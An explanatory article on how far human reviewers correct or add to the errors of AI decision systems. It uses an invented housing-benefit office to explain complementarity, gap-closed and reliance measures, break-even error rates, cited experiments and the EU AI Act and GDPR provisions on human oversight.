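# How much AI error human reviewers can correct: measures, theory and evidence

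## What human review of automated decisions is meant to do

In human review of automated decisions, a person, called the reviewer, checks what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has decided and can accept or change the decision. Hospitals, employers and public authorities use human review as a safeguard against the system's mistakes, although a reviewer can make decisions worse as well as better. European law relies on human review for many decisions with serious effects on people.

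### Four outcomes of a review

Suppose an AI system at a housing benefit office grants or refuses each application, and an official looks at the result before the office sends the decision letter. The system refuses one applicant because her recorded income is above the limit.

Suppose the refusal is wrong because the record treats a single back payment of wages as monthly income. The official may notice this and correct the error by granting the benefit. Or he may glance at the figure, see that it exceeds the limit, and sign the refusal without correcting it. If the applicant does earn too much, the official may confirm the refusal, but he may also misread an exemption in the rules and grant a benefit to which she isn't entitled.

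| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| **AI decision was wrong** | Error corrected | Error missed |
| **AI decision was right** | Right decision kept | Right decision spoiled |

When the only choices are to grant or refuse, changing a wrong decision always makes it right. If the system also sets the amount, the official can replace one wrong sum with another, which still counts as "error missed". The table also assumes a standard of correctness that is independent of both the official and the system. Benefit law provides one, at least in principle. In hiring or medicine, the standard may be a later event or the judgment of an expert panel, and sometimes nobody can establish whether a decision was right.

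Reviewers can change correct decisions to wrong ones as well as correct errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for oversight that draws on computer science, psychology and law, warns that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil. An office that counts only the corrections will therefore always conclude that its reviewers are helping, even if they add errors overall.

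### Three comparisons

A claim that people and AI "work well together" can be based on comparing the pair with the human alone, the AI alone, or the better of the two. The invented figures below, for three benefit offices, show how much the results of these comparisons can differ. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of correct decisions, and the last three give differences in percentage points.

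| Office | Official alone | AI alone | AI plus official | Against official alone | Against AI alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 87 | +7 | −3 | −3 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 87 | −3 | +7 | −3 |
| C | 80 | 90 | 93 | +13 | +3 | +3 |

Officials in Office A decide better with the AI than they did before it arrived, so the AI helps them. But the office would do better still by sending out the AI's decisions unreviewed, because its officials introduce more errors than they correct. An office that already has the AI's answer can choose whether to add an official's review, which costs money in salaries and delays decisions. Whether review is worth adding therefore depends on how its results compare with those of the AI alone.

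Office B easily passes that test. Its officials remove many of the AI's errors, but they would make fewer mistakes if they had never seen its answers. The office should keep the reviewers as long as it keeps the AI, but it might also consider whether speed, cost or some other benefit justifies keeping the AI.

Only Office C achieves complementarity, which means that the human and AI together do better than either does alone. Complementarity implies that review is worth adding on grounds of accuracy, because the two together beat the AI alone. Review can also improve on the AI's accuracy without achieving complementarity, as Office B shows. When the AI is more accurate than the human, though, any result that beats the AI also beats the human, so it achieves complementarity.

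Gaube and colleagues draw a related distinction between three ways oversight can reduce harm, listed here from least to most difficult. In a handover, a person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy, their word for complementarity, requires people to intervene on wrong outputs while leaving the good ones alone.

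### Why a reviewer might see what the AI misses

An official can improve on the system only in cases where it is wrong and he would be right. One reason to expect such cases is that the official and the system have different information. The official can telephone the applicant, or he may know that a local employer pays wages in arrears. He loses this advantage if he sees only the fields that the system has already used.

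People and machines may also process the same information differently. A system trained on thousands of past applications can misjudge a household unlike any of them, while a person can reason about that household directly. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) report two such hopes from earlier literature, that people may be better at judging single or unusual cases and at bringing ethical considerations and social norms into a decision. Critics of oversight doubt that anyone can yet combine human and machine abilities reliably.

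A reviewer can be useful without being more accurate than the AI overall, but he must be able to tell which cases need his judgement, which is difficult. Suppose an official is right in 80% of cases and a system is right in 90%. When they disagree over whether to grant or refuse an application, the system is right more often than he is. If he always followed his own opinion, accuracy would fall to 80%. Sterz and colleagues also report that critics find it ironic that developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts and organisations then appoint those same experts to oversee them.

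### Why a reviewer might miss it too

The best-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system's output. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the benefit office, an official with this bias would treat the refusal itself as evidence that the applicant earns too much, and so would never open the wage slips that prove otherwise.

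Automation bias is a tendency in the reviewer, while overreliance is the act of accepting a wrong AI decision. The two often occur together, but an official can also accept a wrong refusal after a careful search because the file contains no sign of the mistake. Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little, or are too confident in themselves, make the opposite mistake and override accurate outputs. Warning reviewers not to trust the system may therefore reduce overreliance but lead them to override more correct decisions.

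*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, illustrates how the habit forms with the example of a radiologist who works with a highly accurate system and, after the hundredth scan, drifts from evaluating the image to confirming the system's output. The article cites classic flight-simulator studies that found error rates of around 55% in scenarios where the information needed to catch the error was available. That figure comes from older research on pilots, so it is weak evidence of how often a benefits official would err.

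Besides bias, a lack of time or skill can keep reviewers from catching errors. An official with two minutes per file cannot reconstruct a year of irregular earnings, however alert he is, and he cannot recognise a misapplied exemption if he has never learned the rule. Skill may also fade. The World Economic Forum article argues that reviewers stay competent through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts and writes none of her own. The argument is plausible, but the article does not measure how quickly skills are lost.

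Sterz and colleagues combine these points into four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs causal power, meaning an action that actually changes the result, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when. They also need self-control, which can fail when a dull job makes the mind wander, and intentions that fit the role. An official who has the wage slips and understands the rules still fails the first condition if his corrections go into a queue that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues speak of "pseudo-options" in such cases. They also cite research in which human operators did identify errors made by automated systems.

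### Which decisions the reviewer sees, and when

In the arrangement described so far, the official reviews every decision with the AI's answer in front of him. He has a chance to catch any error, but he could also wrongly change any correct decision, and he has less time for each one.

An office can instead send only selected decisions to a reviewer. This is a form of routing, which means deciding case by case whether to use the AI's answer or the human's. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique for this called conformal prediction. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set holds a single answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it holds several, a person chooses among them. They report that limiting the person's choice to the set produced more accurate decisions for certain tasks.

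If people review only the decisions the system is unsure about, they never see the errors it makes with confidence. Review prompted by complaints also misses errors, mainly those in the applicant's favour. Someone wrongly refused housing benefit has good reason to object, but hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too generous.

In a third arrangement, the official decides first and sees the AI's answer afterwards. He assesses the wage slips before he sees any refusal from the AI, which should reduce automation bias. However, he has to decide every case by hand, and when the AI disagrees with him, he can still defer to it too much or too little.

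In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) say designers should choose this order of events deliberately. They say the same about whether the system should act unless someone halts it or should wait for approval. If an official does nothing, a refusal stands under the first rule but does not take effect under the second. Wilson and colleagues do not test these designs against each other. They object that "human in the loop" covers all of them and so conveys very little about what the person does.

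Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which developers study many results and retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight can lower the AI's error rate, whereas a reviewer in the benefit office can only correct the errors it makes.

### What the law requires

Two European laws rely heavily on review of this kind. The first is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the full text of its provision on human oversight, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier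 explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act obliges providers to enable awareness of the bias, and that it divides responsibility for mitigating the bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that deploy their systems. People who are aware of the bias can still be affected by it. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

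These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the AI Act and to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product legislation in Annex I. Annex III includes recruitment and certain systems that control access to essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of an application for a public benefit, where an opaque system could unfairly disadvantage someone. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use before the duties began, providers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

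The second law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by national or EU law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people keep at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must itself provide suitable safeguards.

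Whether Article 22 applies to a decision depends largely on the meaning of "solely". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated where it takes place without human intervention. Read literally, that would let an office avoid Article 22 by having someone click "confirm". According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators reject token review and expect a reviewer with the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the data. The United Kingdom's version of the law, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, similarly counts a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The EU's wording may change, since the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a negotiating position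 on data protection reform on 21 October 2026, and the National Law Review's *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes the GDPR talks as still open.

### Purposes that error rates do not measure

Neither law makes accuracy the sole purpose of review. Article 14 refers to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A simple count of errors treats a family that wrongly loses its housing benefit the same as one that receives a few euros too many.

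Review can also make a decision more legitimate without changing it. If the official hears the applicant out, checks her wage slips and upholds a correct refusal, the number of errors stays the same, but the applicant has had her say before someone who could have decided otherwise, and she knows whom to hold to account. According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make an overseer morally responsible. An official who lacks them provides only the appearance of accountability, because he takes the blame for decisions he could not have prevented, while the agency that chose the system can cite his signature in its own defence.

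## How the possible and actual benefit of review are measured

To find out whether review makes its decisions more accurate, the benefit office needs a sample of cases for which it knows the right answer. For each case it also needs the AI's answer, the answer an official gives without seeing the AI's, and the answer after review. Suppose it has 1,000 such applications, with these invented results before any review:

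| | Officials alone right | Officials alone wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **AI right** | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| **Total** | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

### What officials could correct and what they do correct

The relative performance gap is the share of the AI's errors that humans could correct:

relative performance gap = cases where the AI is wrong and the human right ÷ all cases where the AI is wrong

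In the sample it is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. The office would still make more errors if its officials decided instead of the AI. They would avoid 60 of the AI's errors but make 90 others, raising the total from 100 to 130.

The gap closed is the net fall in errors that review achieves, as a share of the AI's errors:

gap closed = (errors corrected − right decisions spoiled) ÷ all cases where the AI is wrong

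Suppose the officials now review all 1,000 AI decisions, correct 50 errors and change 18 right decisions to wrong ones. The number of errors falls from 100 to 68, so review closes 32% of the gap between the AI's accuracy and perfect accuracy. If the officials had used their own answer only in the 60 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, they would have closed 60% of the gap. They have achieved 32 ÷ 60, or 53%, of the possible benefit.

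Two rates determine this result. The catch rate (c) is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that are right after review, here 50 ÷ 100, or 50%. The wrong-override rate (w) is the share of the AI's right decisions that are wrong after review, here 18 ÷ 900, or 2%. Because the AI is right nine times as often as it is wrong, even a 2% wrong-override rate creates enough new errors to offset more than a third of the corrections.

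The catch rate can differ from the relative performance gap because people may answer differently once they see the AI's decision. An official who would have granted a benefit without the AI may accept its mistaken refusal, which lowers the catch rate. He may also find an error he would otherwise have missed, because the AI's output points him to the right wage slip.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle

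Researchers use different names for these quantities and do not always divide by the same number. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) divide by the total number of cases. They call the share of cases where the human is right and the AI wrong the opportunity, and the share where the human is wrong and the AI right the risk. In the benefit office, the opportunity is 6% and the risk is 9%.

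They use these shares to calculate the accuracy of an oracle, an imaginary selector that picks the right answer whenever the human or the AI gives it. Oracle accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, here 90% + 6% = 96%. The oracle fails only on the 40 applications that both the AI and the officials get wrong.

Shi and colleagues compare the oracle with the more accurate of its two sources. The oracle's gain over that source is the opportunity if the AI is more accurate, and the risk if the humans are, because the risk is the share of cases in which only the AI is right. Either way, the gain equals the smaller of the two shares. When the humans are more accurate, this figure understates how much review could improve on the AI alone, because that improvement is still the full opportunity.

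They also use the relative performance gap, which they call q₀ and define as human accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. The same result can look much larger or smaller depending on the denominator. When they compared people with Anthropic's language model Sonnet, the people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of all items, or 36.7% of the model's errors.

In those figures, Shi and colleagues treat the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. An organisation that assigns one reviewer to each case can't assume that this person would correct as many errors as the group of three.

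### Complementarity potential and effect

Counting right and wrong answers works for a decision to grant or refuse, but less well for a benefit amount or a house price. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general measure called loss, which is how far a decision is from the right answer. For a yes-or-no decision, the loss can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For an amount, it can be the difference from the true figure.

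Write H for the humans' average loss when they work alone, A for the AI's and T for the team's. The complementarity potential is the amount by which the better member could still improve, and the complementarity effect is the improvement that the team achieves:

complementarity potential = the smaller of H and A

complementarity effect = the smaller of H and A, minus T

Hemmer and colleagues split the potential into an inherent part and a collaborative part. If the AI is the better member overall, the team can obtain the inherent part by choosing the human's answer whenever it has a smaller loss than the AI's. The collaborative part is the loss that remains even if the team always chooses the better answer, and only an answer better than both can remove it. In the benefit office, the inherent part is 60 of the potential 100 errors and the collaborative part is 40.

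The effect has the same two parts. Suppose that, of the 50 errors the officials corrected, 45 were cases they would have decided correctly alone and 5 were cases neither they nor the AI would have solved alone. The inherent effect is 45. The collaborative effect is 5 minus the 18 good decisions the officials overrode, or −13, so the total is 32. A negative collaborative effect can therefore mean that people overrode good decisions, even if working with the AI also helped them solve some new cases.

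When losses are 0 or 1 and the AI is more accurate than the humans, these quantities give the measures above. The inherent potential divided by the total potential is the relative performance gap, and the effect divided by the total potential is the gap closed. These equivalences fail when the humans are more accurate. In Office B from the earlier example, the official alone was right in 90% of cases, the AI in 80% and the two together in 87%. The complementarity effect is −3 percentage points because the pair did worse than the official alone, but review still closed 35% of the gap by removing 7 of the AI's 20 errors per hundred cases.

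### Two experiments on house prices and images

Hemmer and colleagues applied their measures in two online experiments, each designed around one reason why people and AI might make different errors. In the first, participants estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from an AI trained on the address, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group saw the same kinds of data as the AI, and the other also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. Participants gave their own estimate, saw the AI's estimate with a range of uncertainty, and then gave a final estimate.

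The second experiment tested differences in ability rather than in information. Participants classified 15 distorted images, saw the AI's classification and then gave a final answer. One group worked with an ordinary image classifier and the other with a "complementary" one, which the researchers had trained to do well on images that people find hard. The researchers chose the 15 images so that both classifiers had the same error rate but made different errors.

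The table below shows the results as average errors in dollars for the houses and as percentages of images for the classification task. The last two rows are the potential and the effect, each divided by the AI's own error.

| | Houses without photo | Houses with photo | Images, ordinary AI | Images, complementary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Humans alone | $251,282 | $200,510 | 30.0% | 29.5% |
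| Humans with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Inherent effect | $14,468 | $27,860 | 3.7% | 22.0% |
| Collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 | −1.8% | −9.9% |
| Total effect | $2,985 | $15,071 | 1.9% | 12.1% |
| Relative performance gap | 26% | 38% | 24% | 93% |
| Gap closed | 2% | 9% | 7% | 45% |

The photograph made people better at estimating prices alone and also gave them more to contribute beyond the AI's estimates. Without it, the team's small advantage over the AI was not statistically significant. In the image task, changing which images the AI got wrong raised the share of the gap that was closed from 7% to 45%, although the AI's error rate stayed the same and the two groups of participants were about equally accurate alone.

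Hemmer and colleagues report that participants realised 45% of the inherent potential with the photograph and 89% with the complementary AI. These shares fall to 24% and 49% once the negative collaborative effect, the harm that participants did elsewhere, is included. With the complementary AI, participants turned right answers into wrong ones in at least 9.9% of all classifications. The AI was right about 73% of the time, so this happened to at least one in eight of its right answers.

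The image result is strong evidence that the pattern of errors matters, but weaker evidence that an organisation could obtain such a gain. Each classifier was wrong on just four of the 15 images, an error rate of 26.7%. On the full test set, the complementary classifier had an error rate of 33.75%, against 26.66% for the ordinary one. A developer who trains an AI to complement people may therefore have to give up some accuracy, but the experiment didn't include this loss because both classifiers had the same error rate on the chosen images. Both experiments recruited participants from an online platform, so we can't tell from the results what professional valuers or other trained reviewers would do.

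### Why a team can do better than the oracle

The oracle is an upper limit only for choosing between two existing answers. When one estimate is too high and the other too low, a value between them can be more accurate than either. Suppose a house is worth $700,000, the AI estimates $800,000 and a person estimates $620,000. The oracle picks the person's estimate, which is $80,000 too low, but the average of the two is $710,000, which is only $10,000 too high.

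Something similar can happen when people combine information. The benefit system may calculate the wrong amount because it treats back pay as monthly income, while an official working alone may forget a deduction that the system applies correctly. By comparing the two calculations, the official can fix both mistakes and reach an amount that differs from both. When the only choice is to grant or refuse, the official and the system can both be wrong only if they gave the same answer. Review can then do better than the oracle only if something in the AI's output, such as a breakdown of the applicant's income, makes the official reconsider his own judgement too.

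Hemmer and colleagues found such gains on three of the 15 houses, where the team's estimates were on average more accurate than those of the AI or the humans alone. Across all 15, however, the collaborative effect was negative. People tended to settle between their own estimate and the AI's, so whenever the AI's was the closest to the true price, compromising made the final estimate worse.

Review can therefore realise more than 100% of the possible benefit. If the officials in the 1,000-case sample had corrected 70 errors and made 5 correct decisions wrong, the number of errors would have fallen by 65, which is more than the 60 they could have removed by choosing perfectly between the original answers.

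### Measures of reliance

Other measures describe how people respond to the AI's advice. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following a recommendation when it is correct and not following it when it is incorrect. These two behaviors need separate rates, because someone who accepts every recommendation follows all the incorrect ones as well as the correct ones.

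Schemmer (2023), in *From Competition to Complementarity*, a doctoral thesis, therefore measures the appropriateness of reliance on two dimensions. Both compare a person's first answer with the answer given after seeing the AI's advice:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the original answer, out of those where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

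In the benefit office, the officials working alone were wrong on 90 applications that the AI got right. If all 18 spoiled decisions came from this group, the officials took the AI's answer on the other 72, so their relative AI reliance was 80%. Working alone, they were right on 60 applications that the AI got wrong. They kept their answer on 45 of these, so their relative self-reliance was 75%. This is higher than the catch rate of 50% because it leaves out the 40 AI errors that the officials would also have made alone.

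High scores on both measures do not guarantee that review reduces errors. Suppose a second office has the same scores and the same 100 AI errors, but its officials are less experienced and are wrong on 300 of the applications that the AI gets right. They again correct 50 errors, but they also introduce errors in 20% of those 300 applications, which is 60, so the total number of errors rises from 100 to 110. The reliance measures describe behaviour within each group of disagreements, but the benefit of review also depends on the size of each group.

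Both measures also require people to answer before they see the AI's advice. Hemmer and colleagues used this order in their experiments and acknowledge that it could influence behaviour, because people who see the AI's answer at the start may think less about the task. Such experiments may therefore overstate the benefit of review in an office that shows its officials a finished decision.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks formal statistical grounding. For example, suppose ten files in the benefit office look identical to the official, and the AI is right on nine of them. Accepting all ten is the best he can do, yet the usual definition counts his reliance on the AI as inappropriate for the file it got wrong. To blame him for that error, the office would have to show that the file contained a sign he could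 have noticed.

### Percentage points and relative reductions

The review that reduced errors from 100 to 68 can look trivial or impressive, depending on the comparison:

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, out of all cases | 32 ÷ 1,000 | 3.2 percentage points |
| Increase relative to the AI's right decisions | 32 ÷ 900 | 3.6% |
| Fall relative to the AI's errors (gap closed) | 32 ÷ 100 | 32% |
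| Fall relative to the errors of officials alone | 62 ÷ 130 | 48% |
| Share of the errors that officials could correct | 32 ÷ 60 | 53% |

An office deciding whether review is worth its cost needs the change in percentage points, which measures how many applicants benefit. If a better AI made 10 errors in 1,000 cases and review still closed 32% of the gap, only about three more applicants per thousand would receive the right decision. The percentage of the gap closed is more useful for comparing reviewers who work with different systems, because it accounts for how many errors there were to remove. But it becomes unstable when errors are rare. In a sample with 10 AI errors, one more correction raises it by ten percentage points.

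Published percentages often use other denominators. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines an AI assistant for people who check debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. Reviewers with the assistant made 62% fewer errors on one legal requirement, the charge-off balance, than reviewers without it. This is the comparison in the fourth row of the table. It shows that the assistant helped reviewers, but not whether reviewers using the assistant did better than the assistant alone.

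*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI managed stock. The team scored 0.0496 higher than the better of the human-only and AI-only scores. The researchers divided this difference by the better score, 0.4842, to get a gain of about 10.2%. Because the divisor measures success, this percentage is calculated more like the 3.6% in the table than the 32%.

Some ratios measure how much of the AI's advice people adopt instead of how far errors fall. Experts who copied the AI would adopt all of its advice without correcting any of its errors. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), which studied experts who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings, reports a "benefit ratio" of this kind. At the median, teams adopted about 46% of what the study calls the AI's alignment signal, but they typically did not outperform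 the AI alone at identifying individual events.

### When some errors cost more than others

All the percentages given so far for the benefit office treat wrong refusals and wrong grants as equally bad. With the general loss that Hemmer and colleagues use, an office can assign a larger loss to the errors it considers worse.

Suppose the AI's 100 errors are 40 wrong refusals and 60 wrong grants. The officials correct 10 of the refusals and 40 of the grants. They also overturn 18 correct decisions, changing 15 grants to refusals and 3 refusals to grants. After review, 45 wrong refusals and 23 wrong grants remain. Total errors have fallen by 32%, as before, but five more families have wrongly lost their benefit than without review.

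Review adds 5 wrong refusals and removes 37 wrong grants, so it is clearly beneficial if the two errors are equally harmful. If the office considers a wrong refusal ten times as harmful as a wrong grant, however, review raises the total harm from errors from 460 to 473 units. Its benefit and harm are equal when a wrong refusal is 7.4 times as harmful. Conversely, officials who spoil as many decisions as they correct may still reduce harm if they correct serious errors and introduce minor ones.

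Calculation cannot settle which weights the office should choose. But the office can publish the number of errors of each kind before and after review, so that people who disagree about the weights can work out the result using their own.

### When the reference answers are wrong

All of these measures compare decisions with a reference answer, which may be wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 applications, and the reference is wrong on 50 others. The office will count 100 AI errors when there are only 50. A perfect reviewer would correct those 50 and leave the other decisions alone, but he would still disagree with the reference on the 50 applications where it is wrong. The office would conclude that he had closed 50% of the gap instead of all of it.

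This problem grows as AI systems improve, because mistakes in the reference make up a larger share of the apparent errors. Shi and colleagues included only datasets whose reference answers were at least 90% accurate and on which their screening model scored below 70%. These safeguards are reasonable, but in a dataset at both limits, mistakes in the reference could still account for up to a third of the model's apparent errors.

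Mistakes in the reference can make bad review look good when the reviewers share them, whereas random mistakes tend to hide good review. Suppose the office uses its officials' past decisions as the reference, and those officials have always misread one exemption. When the AI applies the exemption correctly, the office records an error, and when a reviewer overrides the AI and repeats the misreading, the office records a correction. Both the relative performance gap and the gap closed would then be too high.

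The reference can also be an accurate measure of the wrong thing. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) discusses a hospital tool that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need for care. Earlier research had found that this choice contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white patients. If cost were also the reference, a doctor who correctly judged that a patient with low past costs needed treatment would be counted as wrong. The house-price experiment has a milder version of this weakness, because its "true" prices are listing prices, which may differ from what a buyer would pay.

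### An objection from epistemology

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that complementarity should not serve as a gold standard by itself. They object that it lacks a clear theoretical basis and can be established only once the right answers are known. They also object that it compares accuracy only in relative terms and does not account for the size of the improvement or the resources needed to achieve it. They propose treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a human and an AI form a reliable process, alongside other evidence, such as how stable their performance is when the system changes.

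They criticize complementarity as a general standard, but their argument also matters to anyone who uses it to judge whether people rely on AI well. Suppose officials are never right when the AI is wrong. Unless working with the AI leads them to new answers, they can do no better than accept its every decision. The pair then has exactly the AI's accuracy and fails the test of complementarity, although the officials have relied on the AI perfectly. The relative performance gap is zero in this case, which explains the failure.

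A yes-or-no test of complementarity can also fail in the other direction as a measure of good reliance, because a pair can pass it even when the human relies on the AI badly. Participants who worked with the complementary image classifier beat both the AI and their own unaided performance by a wide margin, even though they answered wrongly on at least one in eight of the images it had classified correctly. Ferrario and colleagues also point out that two very inaccurate partners can achieve complementarity by being slightly less inaccurate together.

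The objection about timing is correct but less serious. An official with a file in front of him can use neither complementarity nor the gap closed to decide whether to trust the AI. The office can still use past results to decide whether to keep paying for review, just as it can judge an official by his past decisions. It would have to measure again after an update to the AI or a change in the applicants, since either could alter the result.

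Reporting the gap closed partly answers the complaint about size, because it distinguishes a fall of 1% from one of 32%. Ferrario and colleagues accept that a continuous measure can replace the yes-or-no test but say their main argument still stands. They are right that the measure still leaves out the resources that review uses. If each review takes ten minutes, the officials spend about 167 hours on the 1,000 applications, or more than five hours for each error they remove on balance. Whether that time is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong decision harms the applicant.

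*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a standard definition, from Donahue and colleagues, that averages losses across types of cases before comparing the team with its members. Ferrario and colleagues warn that such an average can conceal failures for particular groups. The gap closed has the same problem. Suppose 60 of the AI's 100 errors concern employees and 40 concern self-employed applicants, whose accounts are harder to read. If the officials correct 46 errors and spoil 3 correct decisions among the employees, errors in that group fall from 60 to 17. If they correct 4 errors and spoil 15 correct decisions among the self-employed, errors in that group rise from 40 to 51. The total is again 68 and the gap closed is again 32%, although self-employed applicants would be better off without the review.

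## How the benefit depends on catching mistakes

The officials who reduced 100 errors to 68 corrected half of the AI's wrong decisions and made 2% of its right ones wrong. Reviewers with these rates can reduce or increase the total number of errors, depending on how often the AI is wrong.

### The break-even error rate

After review, the remaining errors are the AI's errors that reviewers missed plus the right decisions that they spoiled. If e is the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and w the wrong-override rate, then:

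error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Subtracting this from e and dividing by e gives the share of the gap that review closes:

gap closed = c − w(1 − e)/e

The fraction (1 − e)/e is the number of right decisions for every wrong one, which is nine at an error rate of 10%. Review reduces errors only if the gap closed is above zero, which happens when:

e > w/(c + w)

For these officials the break-even point is 0.02 ÷ 0.52, or about 3.8%. The table applies their two rates to AIs of different accuracy, each deciding 1,000 cases.

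| AI errors before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 16 | 116 | −42% |
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 | −32% |
| 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 | −12% |
| 20 | 10 | 19.6 | 29.6 | +48% |
| 10 | 5 | 19.8 | 24.8 | +148% |

The officials are equally good in every row. When the AI makes 20 errors, they still correct half of them, but they also wrongly change about 20 of its 980 correct decisions.

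The same condition can be written as c/w > (1 − e)/e. To meet it, officials must be more than 9 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one when the AI errs in 10% of cases, more than 49 times at 2% and more than 999 times at 0.1%. A better AI therefore needs a reviewer who is better at telling wrong decisions from right ones, and catching more errors is not enough. If these officials caught all 20 errors but still spoiled 2% of the right decisions, the number of errors would fall only from 20 to 19.6.

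Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, derive an equivalent condition from how people use advice. They assume that a person's chance of being right on a given task doesn't depend on whether the AI is right. The AI alone then does better than a person with its advice if:

odds that the AI is right ÷ odds that the person is right > share of wrong advice ignored ÷ share of right advice ignored

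Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases (odds of 9 to 1) and an official in 80% (4 to 1). The ratio of these odds is 2.25, so for review to improve on the AI, the official must be more than 2.25 times as likely to ignore advice when it is wrong as when it is right. If he is equally likely to ignore right and wrong advice, review can improve on the AI only if he is more accurate than it is.

Fügener and colleagues also ran simulations with data from an experiment in which online workers sorted 100 images into ten classes. The AI classified 77 of the images correctly. In the part of the data where the AI was more accurate than people, it beat an unaided person by 25.9 percentage points, while people with its advice did so by only 21.5. Where the AI was less accurate, it did 8.2 points worse than an unaided person, while people with its advice did 1.9 points better. People with advice were therefore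 about 10 points more accurate than the AI where it was weaker than people, but more than 4 points less accurate than the AI where it was stronger.

### When the AI improves, its errors change too

The break-even formula is arithmetic and holds for any set of cases with known answers. Using it to predict results with a new AI also requires assuming that c and w stay the same, which may easily be false.

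Suppose a new version of the benefit system makes 50 errors instead of 100. If the developers removed the 50 errors that officials used to correct, officials catch none of the remaining 50. They also wrongly change 2% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 19 errors and brings the total to 69, compared with 68 under the old system. If the developers instead removed the 50 errors that officials used to miss, officials catch all of the remaining 50, and the only errors left are the 19 they introduce. The two new versions are equally accurate before review, but after review the first leaves more than three times as many errors as the second.

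Real updates will fall somewhere in between. There is some reason to expect the less favourable direction, because the errors that people notice easily are also the easiest for developers to find and fix.

### Noticing an error and fixing it

An official who notices that a benefit amount is wrong may still replace it with another wrong figure. The catch rate is then a product:

catch rate = share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors fixed correctly

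Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say that error detection depends on both the overseer's ability to identify errors and how well the available interventions work.

Skill at fixing mistakes also affects the wrong-override rate, because an official who wrongly suspects a correct amount does no harm if he recalculates it and gets the same figure. Suppose the officials notice 62.5% of wrong amounts, suspect 10% of right ones, and calculate the right amount in 80% of the files they rework. Their catch rate is 62.5% × 80% = 50%, and their wrong-override rate is 10% × 20% = 2%, as before.

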